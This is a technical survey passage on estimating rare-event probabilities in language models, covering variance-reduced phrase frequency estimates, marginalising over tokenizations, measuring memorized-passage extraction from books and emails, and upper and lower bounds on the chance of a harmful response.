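Here t runs over the steps of one sampled output and a runs over the vocabulary, including the end token. The final estimate is the average of this quantity over all samples. Under a mild technical condition, it is unbiased for any potential, because the actual changes equal their expected values on average.

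The ideal potential is the expected final count given the prefix. In the small tree, the count is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. The ideal potential there is 0.113 at the prompt, 0 after a, 0.11 after b and 0.40 after c. The first token is a, b or c with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The expected potential after one step is 0.3 × 0.11 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.113, so the expected change is zero, as it is at every later step. Every sample therefore gives an estimate of exactly 0.113, with zero variance.

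The ideal potential at the prompt equals the probability being estimated, and computing it means summing over the whole tree. The potential therefore has to be an approximation that takes less computation. For example, one kind of watermark makes a model favor a changing "green" list of tokens, and a detector checks whether a text has enough of them. Re and colleagues used as their potential the chance of detection if every remaining token were green with the same fixed probability, which is a simple binomial calculation. This reduced the variance by a median of 36% with no extra model calls, though it didn't help in about 7% of cases. For the rare events in a later section, potentials learned from samples gave a median reduction of about 12%.

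### When averaging raises the variance

The guarantee for a single estimate doesn't extend to a sum whose terms the program averages separately. Errors in different terms may cancel, and averaging one term can remove an error that was offsetting another. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) showed this for estimates of how well a decision-making policy would perform. In one of its two-step examples, the step-by-step version had twice the variance of the cruder one.

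KL divergence measures how far one model's distribution is from another's. It is the average, over outputs from the first model, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) stated that their step-by-step estimator of this quantity never has a higher variance than plain sampling. Re and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, give a counterexample.

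Model p writes ax or bx, each with probability 1/2. Model q writes ax or bx with probability 1/4 each, and bz with probability 1/2. The ratio is 2 for both of p's outputs, so every plain sample returns log 2, or about 0.69, and the variance is zero. Split by step, the 0.69 is made up as follows:

| Output | First step | Second step | Plain total | Total after averaging each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
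| ax | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.14 |
| bx | −0.41 | 1.10 | 0.69 | 1.24 |

Averaging replaces both first-step values with 0.14. It doesn't change the second-step values, because p has only one possible second token in each case. The mean is still 0.69, but the variance rises from zero to 0.30.

In general, let D be the plain estimate minus the potential estimate. The potential estimator has the lower variance only if the covariance between the plain estimate and D is more than half the variance of D. To guard against a poor potential, Re and colleagues use D as a control variate, a correction term with a known average:

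plain estimate − α × D.

Since D is zero on average, any fixed α leaves the estimate unbiased. α = 0 gives plain sampling, and α = 1 gives the potential estimator. The best α is the covariance of the plain estimate and D, divided by the variance of D, and it never gives a higher variance than plain sampling. In the counterexample, the plain estimate never varies, so the best α is 0.

The protection is weaker in practice, because the program has to estimate α from samples. To avoid bias, it fits α on some of the samples and applies it to the others. Re and colleagues estimated KL divergence for 4,096 combinations of a prompt and a pair of models, and the potential estimator had a higher variance than plain sampling in 63 of them. Fitting α reduced the median variance in these 63 from 113% to 97% of plain sampling's, but about a third still had a higher variance.

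### Scoring a phrase at every position

The obvious potential for a phrase, the number of times it has appeared so far, barely reduces the variance. This count changes only when the phrase is complete, so there is nothing to average until a sample contains all but the end of the phrase, which seldom happens for a rare phrase. Even for single words, the median variance was more than 99% of that of plain sampling, probably because a word is counted only once the next token shows that it has ended.

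A better potential credits the phrase to the position where it starts. At every position in every sample, the program computes the probability that the model would write the phrase next, whether or not the sample contains it. For a phrase with three tokens, w₁, w₂ and w₃, this is

p(w₁ | prefix) × p(w₂ | prefix, w₁) × p(w₃ | prefix, w₁, w₂) × p(boundary | prefix, w₁, w₂, w₃).

The boundary term is the probability that the phrase ends there, so "good" doesn't count when it is part of "goodness". If the four factors are 0.001, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the position contributes their product, 0.00009, to the expected count, whereas a plain count would almost certainly add zero. The formula covers only the phrase's standard division into tokens, and the program still counts occurrences in the samples that are divided any other way.

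Generating the sample already produces the first factor. The other three each need one extra token evaluation, so every position takes four evaluations instead of one. A phrase of L tokens takes L extra evaluations per position, or L + 1 in total. Generating 4,000 samples of 100 tokens takes 400,000 evaluations, and scoring one three-token phrase takes another 1.2 million. The same computation could generate 16,000 plain samples, so the method is worthwhile only if it reduces the variance per sample to less than a quarter of plain sampling's.

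### Results for 7,647 phrases

Re and colleagues took 7,647 phrases of one to six words from the English texts of an eye-tracking study. They used 4,000 GPT-2 samples to estimate each phrase's frequency, meaning its share of all phrases with the same number of words. They found the variance of plain sampling from a separate set of 4 million samples, then multiplied the ratio of the two variances by L + 1 to account for the extra computation.

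The median of this ratio, adjusted for computation, was 1.24%, so for half of the phrases the potential estimator could match plain sampling's precision with at most about an eightieth of the computation. The median covers only the 3,700 phrases whose ratio the team could estimate with a relative standard error of at most 2, which is a loose standard. Replacing each ratio with the top of its 95% confidence interval raises the median to 2.56%.

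The savings depend heavily on how rare the phrase is. This table covers the 2,831 phrases whose frequency was known most reliably:

| Frequency of the phrase | Median ratio, all phrases | Median ratio, three-token phrases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 0.58% | 0.54% |
| 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 2.8% | 2.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 13% | 8.5% |
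| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 31% | too few phrases |
| above 1 in 1,000 | 71% | too few phrases |

When the team estimated expected counts instead of frequencies, the median ratio was 124% for words that appeared between one and ten times per output, so plain sampling was better.

No phrase of seven or more tokens appeared in the 4 million plain samples. The potential estimator gave a finite estimate for every one of them from 4,000 samples, but these estimates can't be checked against plain counts. They also depend on which prefixes the model happened to produce. If a phrase is likely only in a context that comes up once in 100,000 outputs, 4,000 samples will usually miss that context. The estimate will then be too low, and its standard error may not reflect this.

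### Word frequency and reading times

*Revisiting the Estimation of Unigram Surprisal in Computational Psycholinguistics* (Hopton, Re and colleagues, 2026) applies the same method to single words. A word's unigram surprisal is the negative logarithm of its overall frequency, and its contextual surprisal is the negative logarithm of its probability given the words before it. Psychologists use both to predict how long people look at a word when reading. They usually estimate unigram surprisal from word counts in a collection of texts and contextual surprisal from a language model. Hopton and colleagues argue that both should come from the same model.

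Precision matters more for surprisal because it is computed from the logarithm of the frequency. Suppose a word's true frequency is 0.01, and an unbiased estimator returns 0.005 or 0.015 equally often. The true surprisal is 6.64 bits, but the average estimate is 6.85 bits. Surprisal estimates from an unbiased frequency estimator are always too high on average unless the frequency estimate has no variance. A word with a count of zero has no usable surprisal estimate.

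The experiments used text sampled from mGPT, a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 61 languages. For the English words in the reading data, averaging over next-token probabilities gave a mean variance 10 to 13 times lower than counting, with the same number of samples. Even with 10 million samples, counting missed words from the reading data in all 11 languages tested, including more than half of the Finnish words.

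With 500 samples, counting took 3.8 seconds per word, while the lower-variance method took 86 seconds for a one-token word and 330 seconds for a four-token word. The times for one-token words differ by a factor of 23, although Hopton and colleagues write that the two methods need similar amounts of computation for these words. For the average English word, counting in more samples might have been a faster way to lower the variance.

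These timings also suggest that L + 1 can be a poor guide to running time, since it predicts factors of 2 and 5 where the measured factors are 23 and 87. If the phrase experiment's compute estimates were too low by the same factors, its median ratio would be about 14% to 22% instead of 1.24%. That would still be a large saving in computation for rare phrases, but plain counting would be better for many common ones.

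In the reading data, unigram surprisal predicted reading times better than contextual surprisal did, as earlier studies had found with word frequencies estimated from counts. The difference between the two surprisals, which measures how much the context raises a word's probability, predicted reading times significantly better when both came from mGPT.

The sampled text was skewed towards Hebrew, Greek and Russian, so many of the prefixes may have been of little use for estimating word frequencies in other languages. The team therefore added a version that groups the prefixes by language and samples from each group.

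## One written string with many tokenizations

The previous section scored each phrase as one particular sequence of tokens, but a model can often write the same characters with different tokens. If every substring of "cat" is a token, the model can write the word as cat, ca + t, c + at or c + a + t. Each tokenization has its own probability, and the probability of the written word is the sum of these four probabilities. So even the probability of one fixed string can be a marginal over tokenizations.

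A string of n characters has n − 1 places where one token could end and the next begin, which allows up to 2^(n−1) tokenizations. Real vocabularies contain only some of the possible substrings, so the actual number is smaller, but it still grows exponentially with length. In *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*, Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2024) counted 78 ways for GPT-2 to write "Hello, world", out of the 2,048 that its 12 characters would allow. The abstract of *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, by Geh, Zhang and colleagues, has more than 10²⁶⁷ tokenizations under Llama 2's vocabulary.

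### The canonical tokenization

Most current models use byte-pair encoding (BPE) to turn text into tokens. A BPE tokenizer starts with single bytes (one for an English letter, usually three for a Chinese character) and joins neighboring pieces following a fixed list of merges. The same text therefore always produces the same tokens, called its canonical tokenization. Models normally train only on canonical tokenizations, and people who want a string's probability usually score only the canonical one.

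With some invented probabilities, the full calculation for "cat" looks like this:

| Tokenization | Token probabilities | Product |
|---|---|---|
| cat (canonical) | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| ca + t | 0.001 × 0.3 | 0.0003 |
| c + at | 0.002 × 0.05 | 0.0001 |
| c + a + t | 0.002 × 0.1 × 0.2 | 0.00004 |

The sum is 0.02044, and the canonical tokenization accounts for about 98% of it. The canonical probability alone is a lower bound on the sum because it omits the other three tokenizations. Plain Monte Carlo sampling doesn't have this problem, because a program that searches the finished text for "cat" finds the word however the model tokenized it.

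### Why the full sum is hard to compute

Counting the tokenizations of a string takes little work, because a program can move through the string and keep one running total for each position. Adding up their probabilities is harder, because each token's probability depends on which tokens make up all the earlier text. As with events K steps ahead, the program can't combine the tokenizations that reach the same position into one total.

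Geh and colleagues prove that computing the full sum is #P-hard. As in the earlier hardness proof, anyone who knew the sum could count the solutions of a logical formula, but here the encoding uses the tokenizations of a single string. For the formula "(A or B) and C", the string is abcabcabcdd, and the vocabulary contains only a, ab, bc, c and d. The three copies of "abc" represent A, B and C. Each copy has exactly two tokenizations, a + bc for true and ab + c for false, so the string has eight, one for each way of setting the variables.

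The two d's represent the conditions "A or B" and "C". The model gives each d a probability close to one if the earlier tokens satisfy its condition, and close to zero otherwise. Each solution of the formula adds about 0.066 to the sum, and everything else adds almost nothing. Dividing the sum by 0.066 and rounding gives 3, the number of solutions.

Finding the most probable tokenization is also NP-hard, by a similar proof, though the search may be much easier for a trained model than in the worst case. Geh and colleagues searched for the most probable tokenization of an ordinary English sentence, with a limit of one hour, and never found one more probable than the canonical tokenization.

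### Sampling the tokenizations of one string

Geh and colleagues estimate the sum by importance sampling with a restricted proposal, like the one for events K steps ahead. This proposal allows only tokens that match the string's next characters. For "cat", the allowed first tokens have a total probability of 0.023. The program draws the token "cat" 87% of the time, with a weight of 0.023, and the other tokenizations have weights of 0.0069 or less. The expected weight is 0.02044, which equals the exact sum.

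Earlier studies used other proposals. In *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations*, Cao and Rimell (2021) sampled from the tokenizer itself. They could do this because their unigram tokenizer, unlike BPE, assigns a probability to every tokenization. In *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) designed a proposal that works with any tokenizer. It goes through the text roughly word by word, uses the model to score up to 128 tokenizations of each word, and draws one in proportion to its probability.

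### How much the other tokenizations add

Cao and Rimell trained English and German models on news articles and measured their perplexity, which is lower when a model gives a text a higher probability. Including other tokenizations in a text's probability reduced perplexity by about 0.3% on English news that was not in the training data, and by up to 1.9% on abstracts of scientific papers.

Chirkova and colleagues tested GPT-2 and BLOOM, a multilingual model, on texts of up to 800 tokens. The gap in log-likelihood (the log-probability of the text) was below 0.5% in eight of their 16 combinations of model and dataset and just above 0.5% in two more, though they describe it as no more than 0.5% in most cases. The largest gaps were 1.3% for Basque, 1.6% for Twitter posts and 2% for transcribed speeches.

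A small gap in log-likelihood per character can become a large gap in probability, because it adds up over the length of the text. GPT-2's gap on Wikipedia text was 0.45%, or 0.005 bits per character. At that average rate, the canonical tokenization would underestimate the probability of a 10-character string by about 3%, and that of a 1,000-character passage by a factor of 32.

The gap varies widely from word to word. For 90% of the words in the Wikipedia text, the canonical tokenization had more than 99.9% of the probability under the proposal. For 0.7% of words, such as "temnospondyls" and "semiaquatic", it had less than half. Chirkova and colleagues suggest that such words were rare in the training data, so the model doesn't give their canonical tokens much more probability than the alternatives.

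They also checked their estimates against exact sums over all tokenizations for seven short strings. Their figures imply that the canonical tokenization accounts for more than 99.9% of the probability of "It's Friday today" but only about 55% of the probability of "runspiration from quotes".

Geh and colleagues estimated the full sum over tokenizations for answers to multiple-choice questions, using Gemma, Llama 2 and Mamba. As they drew more samples, the estimates converged on the canonical probability, and the sum was never meaningfully higher. The least accurate estimates came from runs that never drew the canonical tokenization.

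Some words were exceptions. Gemma assigned 52% of the probability of "tongueless" to the tokenization tongue + less and 47% to the canonical one. For the invented word "Hypnopaturist", the canonical tokenization Hyp + nop + atu + rist received only 0.04% of the probability, while Hyp + no + patu + rist received more than 99%.

Vieira and colleagues report a much larger overall effect. Including other tokenizations reduced average bits per byte by 16% to 19% for four models, including Llama 3.1 8B, but they used only 4,000 bytes of Wikipedia text. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2025) later compared Vieira and colleagues' method with a new one that leaves out noncanonical tokenizations, using 10,000 passages. With Llama 3 1B, the two methods showed no measurable difference in how well they predicted the text, so a gap of 16% is unlikely to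 be typical.

### A lower bound without generation

Importance sampling is slow because the model has to generate each tokenization one token at a time. In *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization*, Pohl, Cognetta and colleagues (2025) choose the tokenizations without using the model, then score each with a single call to the model. Choosing 10,000 tokenizations of a 300-letter sentence takes less than a second on an ordinary processor.

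Their method first scores every tokenization that splits one canonical token in two, because they found that these have much of the noncanonical probability. For "cat", these are ca + t and c + at, which together have 0.0004 of the remaining 0.00044. The method then adds other tokenizations at random, up to a maximum number of tokens. Since it never counts the same tokenization twice, the total is a guaranteed lower bound on the string's probability.

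In tests on three question-answering datasets, with 1,000 tokenizations per answer, the new method was between 1.4 and 36.5 times faster than importance sampling, with the greatest gains for the largest model. Both methods estimated only the noncanonical part of the sum. Across these tests and others on translation, the importance-sampling estimate was below the new method's lower bound, and so certainly too low, in 52% to 83% of cases. This can happen even with an unbiased estimator, if a few very large weights offset many low estimates. The comparison doesn't show how far the lower bound is from the true value.

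Pohl and colleagues also used the estimates to choose answers. On a set of science questions, the largest model, Gemma 3 27B, was right 81% of the time with the new method, 53% with importance sampling, and 93% with the canonical tokenization alone.

### From tokens to characters and bytes

The sums so far include only token sequences that end exactly where the string ends. The probability that an output begins with "Hello, worl" must also include sequences whose last token runs past that point, such as one ending in " world". Vieira and colleagues define a string's covering as the set of token sequences whose text begins with the string and reaches its end only with the last token. They find the probability that the next character is "d" by dividing the total probability of the covering of "Hello, world" by that of the covering of "Hello, worl".

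This works if every token adds at least one character and leaves the earlier text unchanged, as BPE tokens do. The covering is then finite but can grow exponentially. For GPT-2, the covering of "Hello, worl" has 36,608 members, although the most probable one has 98% of the probability. Vieira and colleagues therefore use beam search to find the most probable members. The error mostly levels off at about eight beams. At that setting, Llama 3.2 1B processed 65 bytes a second.

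Hayase and colleagues make the sum much smaller by assuming that the model generates only canonical token sequences, meaning those its tokenizer would produce. In basic BPE, a sequence is canonical exactly when every pair of neighboring tokens is canonical, so a program can check it pair by pair. Later text can change the canonical tokenization only within a fixed distance of the end of the string, so everything earlier has a single tokenization and the sum covers only the possible tokenizations of the last few characters.

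For 100-character passages, this took an average of 24.2 token evaluations, compared with 23.5 for ordinary scoring and about 2 × 10³⁰ for the full covering. Generating text one byte at a time is still about five times slower than generating tokens, because it takes one model call per byte.

If the assumption is false, the result is a lower bound on the probability that the output begins with the string. For OLMo 2, a family of open models, excluding noncanonical tokens at each step changed the average log-probability by only about 0.03%. The assumption would be much less accurate for a model trained with BPE-dropout, which randomly skips merges so that the model sees many tokenizations of the same word. The pairwise check doesn't work for unigram tokenizers.

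*Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) instead changes the model so that noncanonical tokenizations have zero probability. A string's probability is then the probability of its canonical tokenization. This helps an auditor only if the company runs the changed model, since the probabilities no longer describe the original one.

Byte-level probabilities are also useful for training a small model to imitate a large one with a different vocabulary, as in *Cross-Tokenizer LLM Distillation through a Byte-Level Interface* (2026). Some conversions for this purpose accept errors to save computation. The method in *Breaking the Token Ceiling* (2026) is exact for the first byte of each token but approximate for the later bytes, because it drops shorter tokens that the model could have continued. *Transducing Language Models* (2026) extends the conversion to other units, such as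 words and amino acids.

### When an auditor can ignore the other tokenizations

For a common word in ordinary English, counting only the canonical tokenization is usually enough. It typically misses well under 1% of the word's probability, much less than the sampling error in most audits.

An auditor can often compute the full sum for a single name. A 10-character name has at most 512 tokenizations, and scoring each takes one model call. The hardness theorem becomes a practical obstacle only for longer strings. Scoring just the tokenizations that split one canonical token takes fewer calls but misses the main tokenization of "Hypnopaturist", which moves a boundary instead of adding one.

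The full sum, or a good estimate of it, matters most for rare or invented names, long technical words, code, and languages with little training data. It also matters for long passages, where small gaps build up. The canonical probability is a lower bound, so a low value doesn't prove that the model is unlikely to write the string. For example, the canonical probability of "Hypnopaturist" is about 2,500 times too low.

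The end of the prompt can matter far more than any of this. Given "In the kingdom of the blind, the", GPT-2 assigns " one" a probability of 0.98, according to Vieira and colleagues. If the prompt ends with a space, the probability of "one" falls to 5 × 10⁻⁷, because GPT-2's tokenizer normally makes the space part of the following token. An auditor can avoid this by moving the space from the prompt to the start of the name, or by using a byte-level method. But if users of the real system send prompts that end in a space, and the system tokenizes them in the ordinary way, the low probability is correct for those prompts.

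## The chance that a model reproduces a memorized passage

A language model can sometimes reproduce long passages of its training data word for word. Researchers call these passages "memorized" and use "extraction" to mean prompting the model to reproduce them. Training data can include private details and copyrighted books, so it matters how often this happens.

The usual test takes a 100-token passage from the training data, gives the model the first 50 tokens as a prompt, and treats the next 50 as the target. Computing the probability that the model writes the target exactly takes a single model call. But if a copy with two changed tokens also counts, more than a trillion outputs qualify, which is too many to compute each one's probability and add them up.

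### Scoring the exact passage

Many studies and model release reports don't compute this probability. They run greedy decoding once and check whether the output matches the target. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, proposed using the probability instead, adjusted for the decoding settings. For 250 passages, the team also generated 1,000 outputs each, and the results matched the computed probabilities. (The calculation covers only one tokenization of the target, so it is a lower bound for the written text.)

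Greedy decoding can miss passages that the model reproduces often. In one of the team's examples, the greedy output of Pythia 12B, an open model, matches the target for 36 tokens. The 37th target token is only the second most probable, so greedy decoding picks a different one and doesn't return to the target text. Every other target token is the most probable one given the target text before it. When the model samples from its 40 most probable tokens at each step, it generates the whole target 16.2% of the time.

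*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* has a similar example from *The Great Gatsby*. Under the same top-40 sampling, Llama 1 13B writes the exact passage with probability 0.1431. The greedy output is a slightly different text with probability 0.1477. A greedy test for an exact match would therefore record a failure, even though the model reproduces the passage about once in seven attempts.

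For a passage with probability q, the earlier formula for n clean draws also gives the number of attempts needed for a chance c of seeing it at least once:

n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − q).

For a 90% chance of seeing the *Gatsby* passage, a user needs 15 attempts. A passage with a probability of 0.001 needs about 2,300.

Hayes and colleagues compared the two tests on 10,000 Enron emails from Pythia's training data. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of them from Pythia 2.8B, while sampling could extract up to 9.04% with enough attempts. The greedy test can also overstate what users would see, because sampling needs about 169 attempts per email to match the greedy rate if extraction means a 99.9% chance of getting the passage. The two tests can rank models differently. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B but a lower rate under sampling.

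### Whole books, and how high a probability has to be

Scoring a passage takes so little computation that researchers can score every part of a book. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 200 books on 14 open-weight models. They moved a 100-token window through each book ten characters at a time, which gives about 27,000 passages for *The Great Gatsby*.

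A passage counted as extracted if its probability was at least 0.001. Even if every token in a 50-token passage has a probability of 0.9, the whole passage has a probability of only about 0.005.

The results varied widely between books. For Llama 3.1 70B, passages with a probability of at least 0.01 covered 91% of the first *Harry Potter* book, and those with at least 0.5 covered 43%. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey that was also in the training data, passages that met the lower threshold covered only 0.38%. An average over random passages does not show this difference. For the same model, about 0.6% of passages from the whole collection of books counted as extracted.

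A model might also give a passage a high probability because the text is easy to predict. To check this, the team scored a novel published after the model's training data ended. Apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotes, none of its roughly 62,000 passages reached a probability of 10⁻¹⁵, so the threshold of 0.001 is very cautious.

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) turns this check into a formal test. Suppose an auditor scores 999 passages that the model has never seen and sets the threshold at the highest score. Another unseen passage of the same kind then has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of scoring above the threshold. This guarantee weakens the more the 999 passages differ in kind from the passages being tested for memorization.

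The comparison with unseen text is necessary because a model can correctly predict some short passages it has never seen. OLMo 2 32B reproduced the next ten tokens of unseen Wikipedia articles about 24% as often as it did for articles in its training data, which means that many apparent extractions of this length are good predictions rather than memorized text.

For 50-token passages from books, a variant of the test compares one whole book with a similar unseen one. With Llama 3.1 70B, this gave thresholds between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. Sampling can't practically measure probabilities this small. A computer producing a million samples a second would need about 95 million years to have a 95% chance of seeing a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ once. Cooper and colleagues therefore separate memorization from extraction, and call a passage extractable only if the model is also nearly certain to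 produce it within a realistic number of attempts. A passage that scores below the threshold may still be memorized, because the model might produce it from a different prompt.

### Counting the near-copies

The exact probability excludes near-copies, such as a page with one comma missing, which still count as copies for most purposes. In the *Gatsby* example, the greedy output is a near-copy of this kind, and a third version has a probability of 0.0671. The exact passage and these two versions have a combined probability of 0.3579.

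Llama 1 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so each of the 50 positions in the target has 31,999 possible substitutes. The number of outputs with at most two substitutions is

1 + 50 × 31,999 + 1,225 × 31,999² ≈ 1.25 trillion,

where 1,225 is the number of ways to choose two positions out of 50. A computer that scored a million outputs a second would finish in about two weeks. With up to five substitutions, there are about 7 × 10²⁸ outputs, and the same computer would need about two quadrillion years.

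The main experiments in the near-verbatim study allow up to five edits, which can also be insertions or deletions of tokens, so the set of outputs is even larger. Almost all of these outputs have negligible probability, since most substitutions turn the passage into nonsense, but a program has to find the few that have more.

The alternative is to estimate the total probability of the near-copies by sampling. If that probability is 0.01, the formula above gives about 300 samples for a 95% chance of at least one near-copy. A good estimate takes many more. At a total probability of 0.001, the threshold for extraction, a relative standard error of 10% takes about 100,000 samples per passage, and a book has tens of thousands of passages.

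### Constrained beam search

*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* replaces sampling with a search for the most probable outputs:

1. The program runs the model on the prompt, takes the 40 most probable next tokens, and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. It keeps the best 20.
2. It extends each of these 20 beginnings with its own 40 most probable next tokens, again rescaled. This gives 800 candidates, each with a probability equal to the product of its token probabilities. The program keeps the 20 most probable.
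3. It repeats the second step until the candidates are 50 tokens long. At the last step, it keeps all 800.
4. It discards every candidate that is more than five edits away from the target, and adds up the probabilities of the rest.

As with the beam search described earlier, the sum is a lower bound because it adds the exact probabilities (here under top-40 sampling) of only some of the near-copies. In the *Gatsby* example, the bound is 0.716, about five times the probability of the exact passage. A user would need two attempts for a 90% chance of a near-copy.

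The program processes the 50 tokens of the prompt once, and then 20 tokens at each of 49 further steps, which makes 1,030 tokens in all. Drawing 20 samples takes the same number, if they share the work on the prompt:

| Method | Tokens processed for one passage |
|---|---|
| Scoring the exact passage | 100 |
| Constrained beam search with 20 beams | 1,030 |
| 3,000 samples, to detect a probability of 0.001 | 147,050 |
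| 100,000 samples, to estimate it within about 10% | 4,900,050 |

Scoring the exact passage has a larger speed advantage than the table shows, because it can process all the tokens in parallel, while search and sampling have to generate theirs one at a time.

In another version of the method, the program compares the candidates with the target during the search. It drops a candidate as soon as no ending could bring it within five edits of the target, which leaves more room for the others. If no candidates are left after three steps, the program stops, having processed at most about 110 tokens. This helps when most of a book is not memorized.

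### Why the search works on memorized text

Beam search missed most of the probability when GPT-2 predicted a token a few steps ahead, because the model spread its probability over too many outputs. Memorized text has much lower entropy. If every output had a probability of 0.001, the entropy of the whole 50-token continuation would be about 10 bits. In the GPT-2 prediction task, the entropy was 19.1 bits at K = 4.

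A 50-token output can have a probability of 0.001 only if the model assigns a high probability to almost every token. The geometric mean of the token probabilities must be about 0.87. At most nine of the tokens can have a probability of 0.5 or less, since ten would bring the product below 0.001. Each of the other 41 or more must be the most probable token at its position, because two candidates for the same position can't both have a probability above 0.5. The search keeps the 20 most probable beginnings, so it tends to keep outputs like this.

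The search always finds any output with a probability above 1/21, or about 0.048. It drops a candidate only if 20 others are at least as probable. If the dropped candidate's probability were above 1/21, the 21 probabilities would add up to more than one, which is impossible. A candidate's probability never rises as it gets longer, so an output that ends above 1/21 was above it at every earlier step and was never dropped. All three versions of the *Gatsby* passage given above meet this condition. The search often finds less probable outputs too, but not always.

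### What the search found

For one *Gatsby* passage and Llama 2 7B, the search gave a lower bound of about 0.01, which is 89.4% of the average estimate from three runs of 10,000 samples. The sampled estimate has a standard error of roughly 5% of its value, and this is only one passage, so the search won't always recover the same share of the probability.

The team also tested the OLMo 2 models on passages from 10,000 Wikipedia articles in their training data. These are the shares of passages that counted as extracted from the largest model, with 32 billion parameters:

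| Test | Exact copies only | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy output matches | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability is at least 0.001 | 1.42% | 2.57% |

Both changes to the usual test raise the measured extraction rate, together by about fourfold. For Wikipedia text written after the training data ended, the rates stayed close to zero, so allowing five edits doesn't seem to cause ordinary predictions to be counted as copies.

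For Llama 2 70B, 1,606 passages from *The Great Gatsby* counted as extracted only when near-copies were included. For 1,289 of them, the exact passage had a probability of zero because top-40 sampling excludes at least one of its tokens. Near-copies could still be very likely, with the highest lower bound on their probability reaching 0.863 among the 1,606 passages. Many of the edits are trivial, and in one case with a bound of 0.777, the only difference was a space next to a dash. Llama 2 7B had 76 such passages, so exact matching misses more as models get larger, at least for this book.

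### What a lower bound leaves open

A high lower bound shows that extraction is likely for the given prompt and decoding settings, but a low one doesn't show that it is unlikely. Suppose a passage has 10,000 near-copies, each with a probability of one in a million. Their total probability is 0.01, but the search returns at most 800 outputs, so its bound can't exceed 0.0008. The passage would count as not extracted, although a user would see a near-copy about once in every 100 attempts.

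Lower bounds alone can't show which of two models is more likely to produce a near-copy. If the lower bound is 0.02 for one model and 0.01 for another, the second model's true probability may still be higher. Ruling this out also requires an upper bound on the second model's probability. The version of the method that checks candidates during the search gives an upper bound, but it is often too high to be useful.

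The number of edits is also a crude measure of copying. A phone number with one wrong digit counts as a near-copy but is useless for calling anyone. A close paraphrase may not count, because it may need far more than five edits. These probabilities also all assume that the user prompts the model with the preceding 50 tokens of the original text. Cooper and colleagues found in their study of books that longer prompts revealed more memorized passages. But a product such as ChatGPT may filter out copied text before the user sees it.

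### Use in privacy and copyright

For private data, even a low probability can matter. Hayes and colleagues point out that someone trying to extract a credit card number can check each guess elsewhere, so one success in many attempts may be enough. They suggest a company could estimate how many attempts an extraction would take and limit users to fewer.

A central question in copyright is whether a model itself contains a copy of a book. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, argue that under current US law the answer will probably depend on how easily someone can extract the work. They think a court would probably find a copy of the first *Harry Potter* book in Llama 3.1 70B, which can generate nearly all of it from a short opening prompt. If a passage appears only once in thousands of attempts, they think the model likely contains no copy of it in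 the legal sense, even if the model has memorized it. Lemley has represented AI companies in some of the lawsuits they discuss.

They also write that extraction probabilities for such books are over 95% throughout. The figures from the books study are lower, since passages with a probability of at least 50% cover less than half of *Harry Potter*. Their argument doesn't depend on the 95% figure, because beam search produced nearly the whole book without random sampling.

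Courts have only begun to consider whether a model contains copies of the works it has memorized. In November 2025, a Munich court found that ChatGPT contained a copy of song lyrics, a decision now under appeal. An English court reached the opposite conclusion about the image generator Stable Diffusion. US courts had not yet decided the issue when Lemley and Cooper wrote. The probabilities also matter in class actions, because a model may have memorized one author's book almost completely and another's hardly at all.

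A court using such a probability would also have to consider how the user generates text. With ordinary sampling, a passage with a probability of 0.001 takes about 1,000 attempts on average to produce. But it may still be the most probable continuation of its prompt, and in that case, Lemley and Cooper note, beam search will often produce it on the first attempt.

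## Guaranteed bounds on the chance of a harmful response

The beam search in the previous section gives a lower bound on the probability of a near-copy. To show that a model is safe, an auditor needs an upper bound. A search can also provide this if the program tracks the probability it leaves unexplored.

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to harmful responses. Its program, also called BEAVER, works with any judge that reads only the response and always gives the same verdict on the same text. The results below come from the paper's November 2026 version.

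### Two bounds from a partly explored tree

At any point in a search, each possible response has been judged harmful, judged safe, or left unresolved, and the probabilities of these three groups sum to one. The total probability of the responses judged harmful is a lower bound on the chance of a harmful response. Adding the probability of the unresolved responses gives an upper bound, since all of them could turn out to be harmful.

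Wadhwa and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model that answers a request to list all files in a folder. A response is harmful if it contains a dangerous command such as `rm`, which deletes files. The first model call gives `ls` a probability of 0.60, `echo` 0.15, `rm` 0.12, and three other options a combined 0.13. At each step, BEAVER takes the most probable unresolved item. If that is an unfinished prefix, one model call gives the probabilities of all its continuations. If it is a finished response, the judge checks it without a model call.

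| Model calls so far | Responses judged since the last row | Lower bound on harm | Upper bound on harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | `ls -la` (0.30) and `ls` (0.18), both safe | 0 | 0.52 |
| 7 | `echo ~` (0.10), safe | 0 | 0.42 |
| 8 | `rm -rf /home` (0.09), harmful | 0.09 | 0.42 |

The search stops when no unresolved item has a probability above a chosen tolerance, here 0.08. The remaining 0.33 is spread over items that are each below the tolerance. (The paper bounds the probability of a safe response, so the figures in this section are one minus the published ones.)

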